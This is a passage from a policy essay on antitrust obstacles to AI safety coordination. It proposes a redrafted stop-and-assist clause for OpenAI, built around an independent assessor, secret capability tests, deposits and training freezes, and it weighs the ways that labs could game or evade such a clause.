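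*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei's September essay asked for an antitrust waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Officials were sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

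Kanter's reply is stronger for sharing safety information than for agreeing to limit the speed of development. The government's 2014 cybersecurity guidance allows companies to exchange technical threat information, but Mondaq notes that it does not necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development or the timing of releases. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* was still asking contributors whether such coordination needs special protection.

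Alaga and Schuett suggest that each developer could make its promise independently, and that a shared auditor could pass on test results so that competitors need not talk to each other. They caution that American courts may not accept public benefit as a defence if an arrangement harms competition. OpenAI made its stop-and-assist promise alone, which lowers the antitrust risk, but it could not keep that promise without a deal with a competitor. OpenAI could ask the Justice Department to review a draft of the deal now, before any lab is close to AGI and months of delay would do more harm.

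### A redrafted stop-and-assist clause

A new version of OpenAI's clause could combine several of these designs. The numbers are placeholders:

1. Any developer may apply to an independent assessor. The assessor tests the applicant's strongest model and OpenAI's, whether released or not, on the same secret sample of 500 paid tasks from many occupations.
2. The applicant qualifies if its model outperforms experienced workers on at least 40 percent of the tasks and scores higher than OpenAI's. Its safeguards must be at least as strong as those OpenAI requires for its own models of similar ability.
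3. Before the test, both companies sign these terms and leave a deposit with the assessor, who tells them only whether the applicant has qualified.
4. If it has, OpenAI starts no larger training run for three months and lends the applicant computing power for safety work. If the applicant qualifies again after three months, OpenAI stops competing and assists it for as long as it continues to pass regular tests.
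5. An applicant that qualifies trains nothing more capable than the model it submitted until the assessor approves its safeguards.
6. A company that breaks these terms, or cheats on the test, loses its deposit. OpenAI must give a year's notice before changing them.

The 40 percent threshold is just below the "most economically valuable work" in the Charter's definition of AGI. The draft also uses a test instead of OpenAI's forecast of a rival's success, and holds the rival to OpenAI's own standard of care. Both companies want a high score, so neither has much reason to make its model perform badly.

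A lab that wanted to trigger the clause falsely could train its model to do well on paid office tasks while it remained poor at everything else. Testing the model on a broad, secret sample of tasks would make this harder. The lab could also have people secretly help the model, so the assessor would have to run the model on isolated computers.

Luck could also help a lab qualify. With 500 tasks and scores near 40 percent, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 3 percentage points if the errors are independent. A rival whose model was really 2 points worse than OpenAI's would therefore score higher about 26 percent of the time. It would score higher in two separate tests only about 7 percent of the time, so the second test protects OpenAI from most lucky results. One lucky result would still delay OpenAI's next large training run by three months. A lab that failed could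 also keep applying unless the assessor imposed a waiting period.

A richer competitor could exploit the draft by financing a smaller lab's application, letting that lab accept the freeze on training, and continuing its own work while OpenAI paused. To prevent this, the freeze would have to cover the applicant's main backers too. It would be difficult to define which backers count, because the same large companies invest in several labs.

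A lab that was close to AGI and wanted to win alone could also choose not to apply. The clause would then have no effect, however good the test was. The commitment could let the assessor begin an inquiry itself, but a rival that had signed nothing would not have to let the assessor in.

OpenAI could try to avoid its commitment by tightening its safety standard until no rival met it, although it would then have to meet the same standard itself. More worryingly, it could rush its next model so that no applicant could outscore it. The draft would therefore give OpenAI another reason to race, even though the original clause was meant to prevent racing.

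OpenAI could also break the agreement and forfeit its deposit. Even a $10 billion deposit would be only about 1.2 percent of its March 2026 valuation, and standing aside could cost it far more. A deposit large enough to deter a breach might be more than OpenAI could pay or any assessor could hold. The draft would therefore need a court that could order OpenAI to comply, and such an order would be more likely if OpenAI wrote the promise into its certificate of incorporation.
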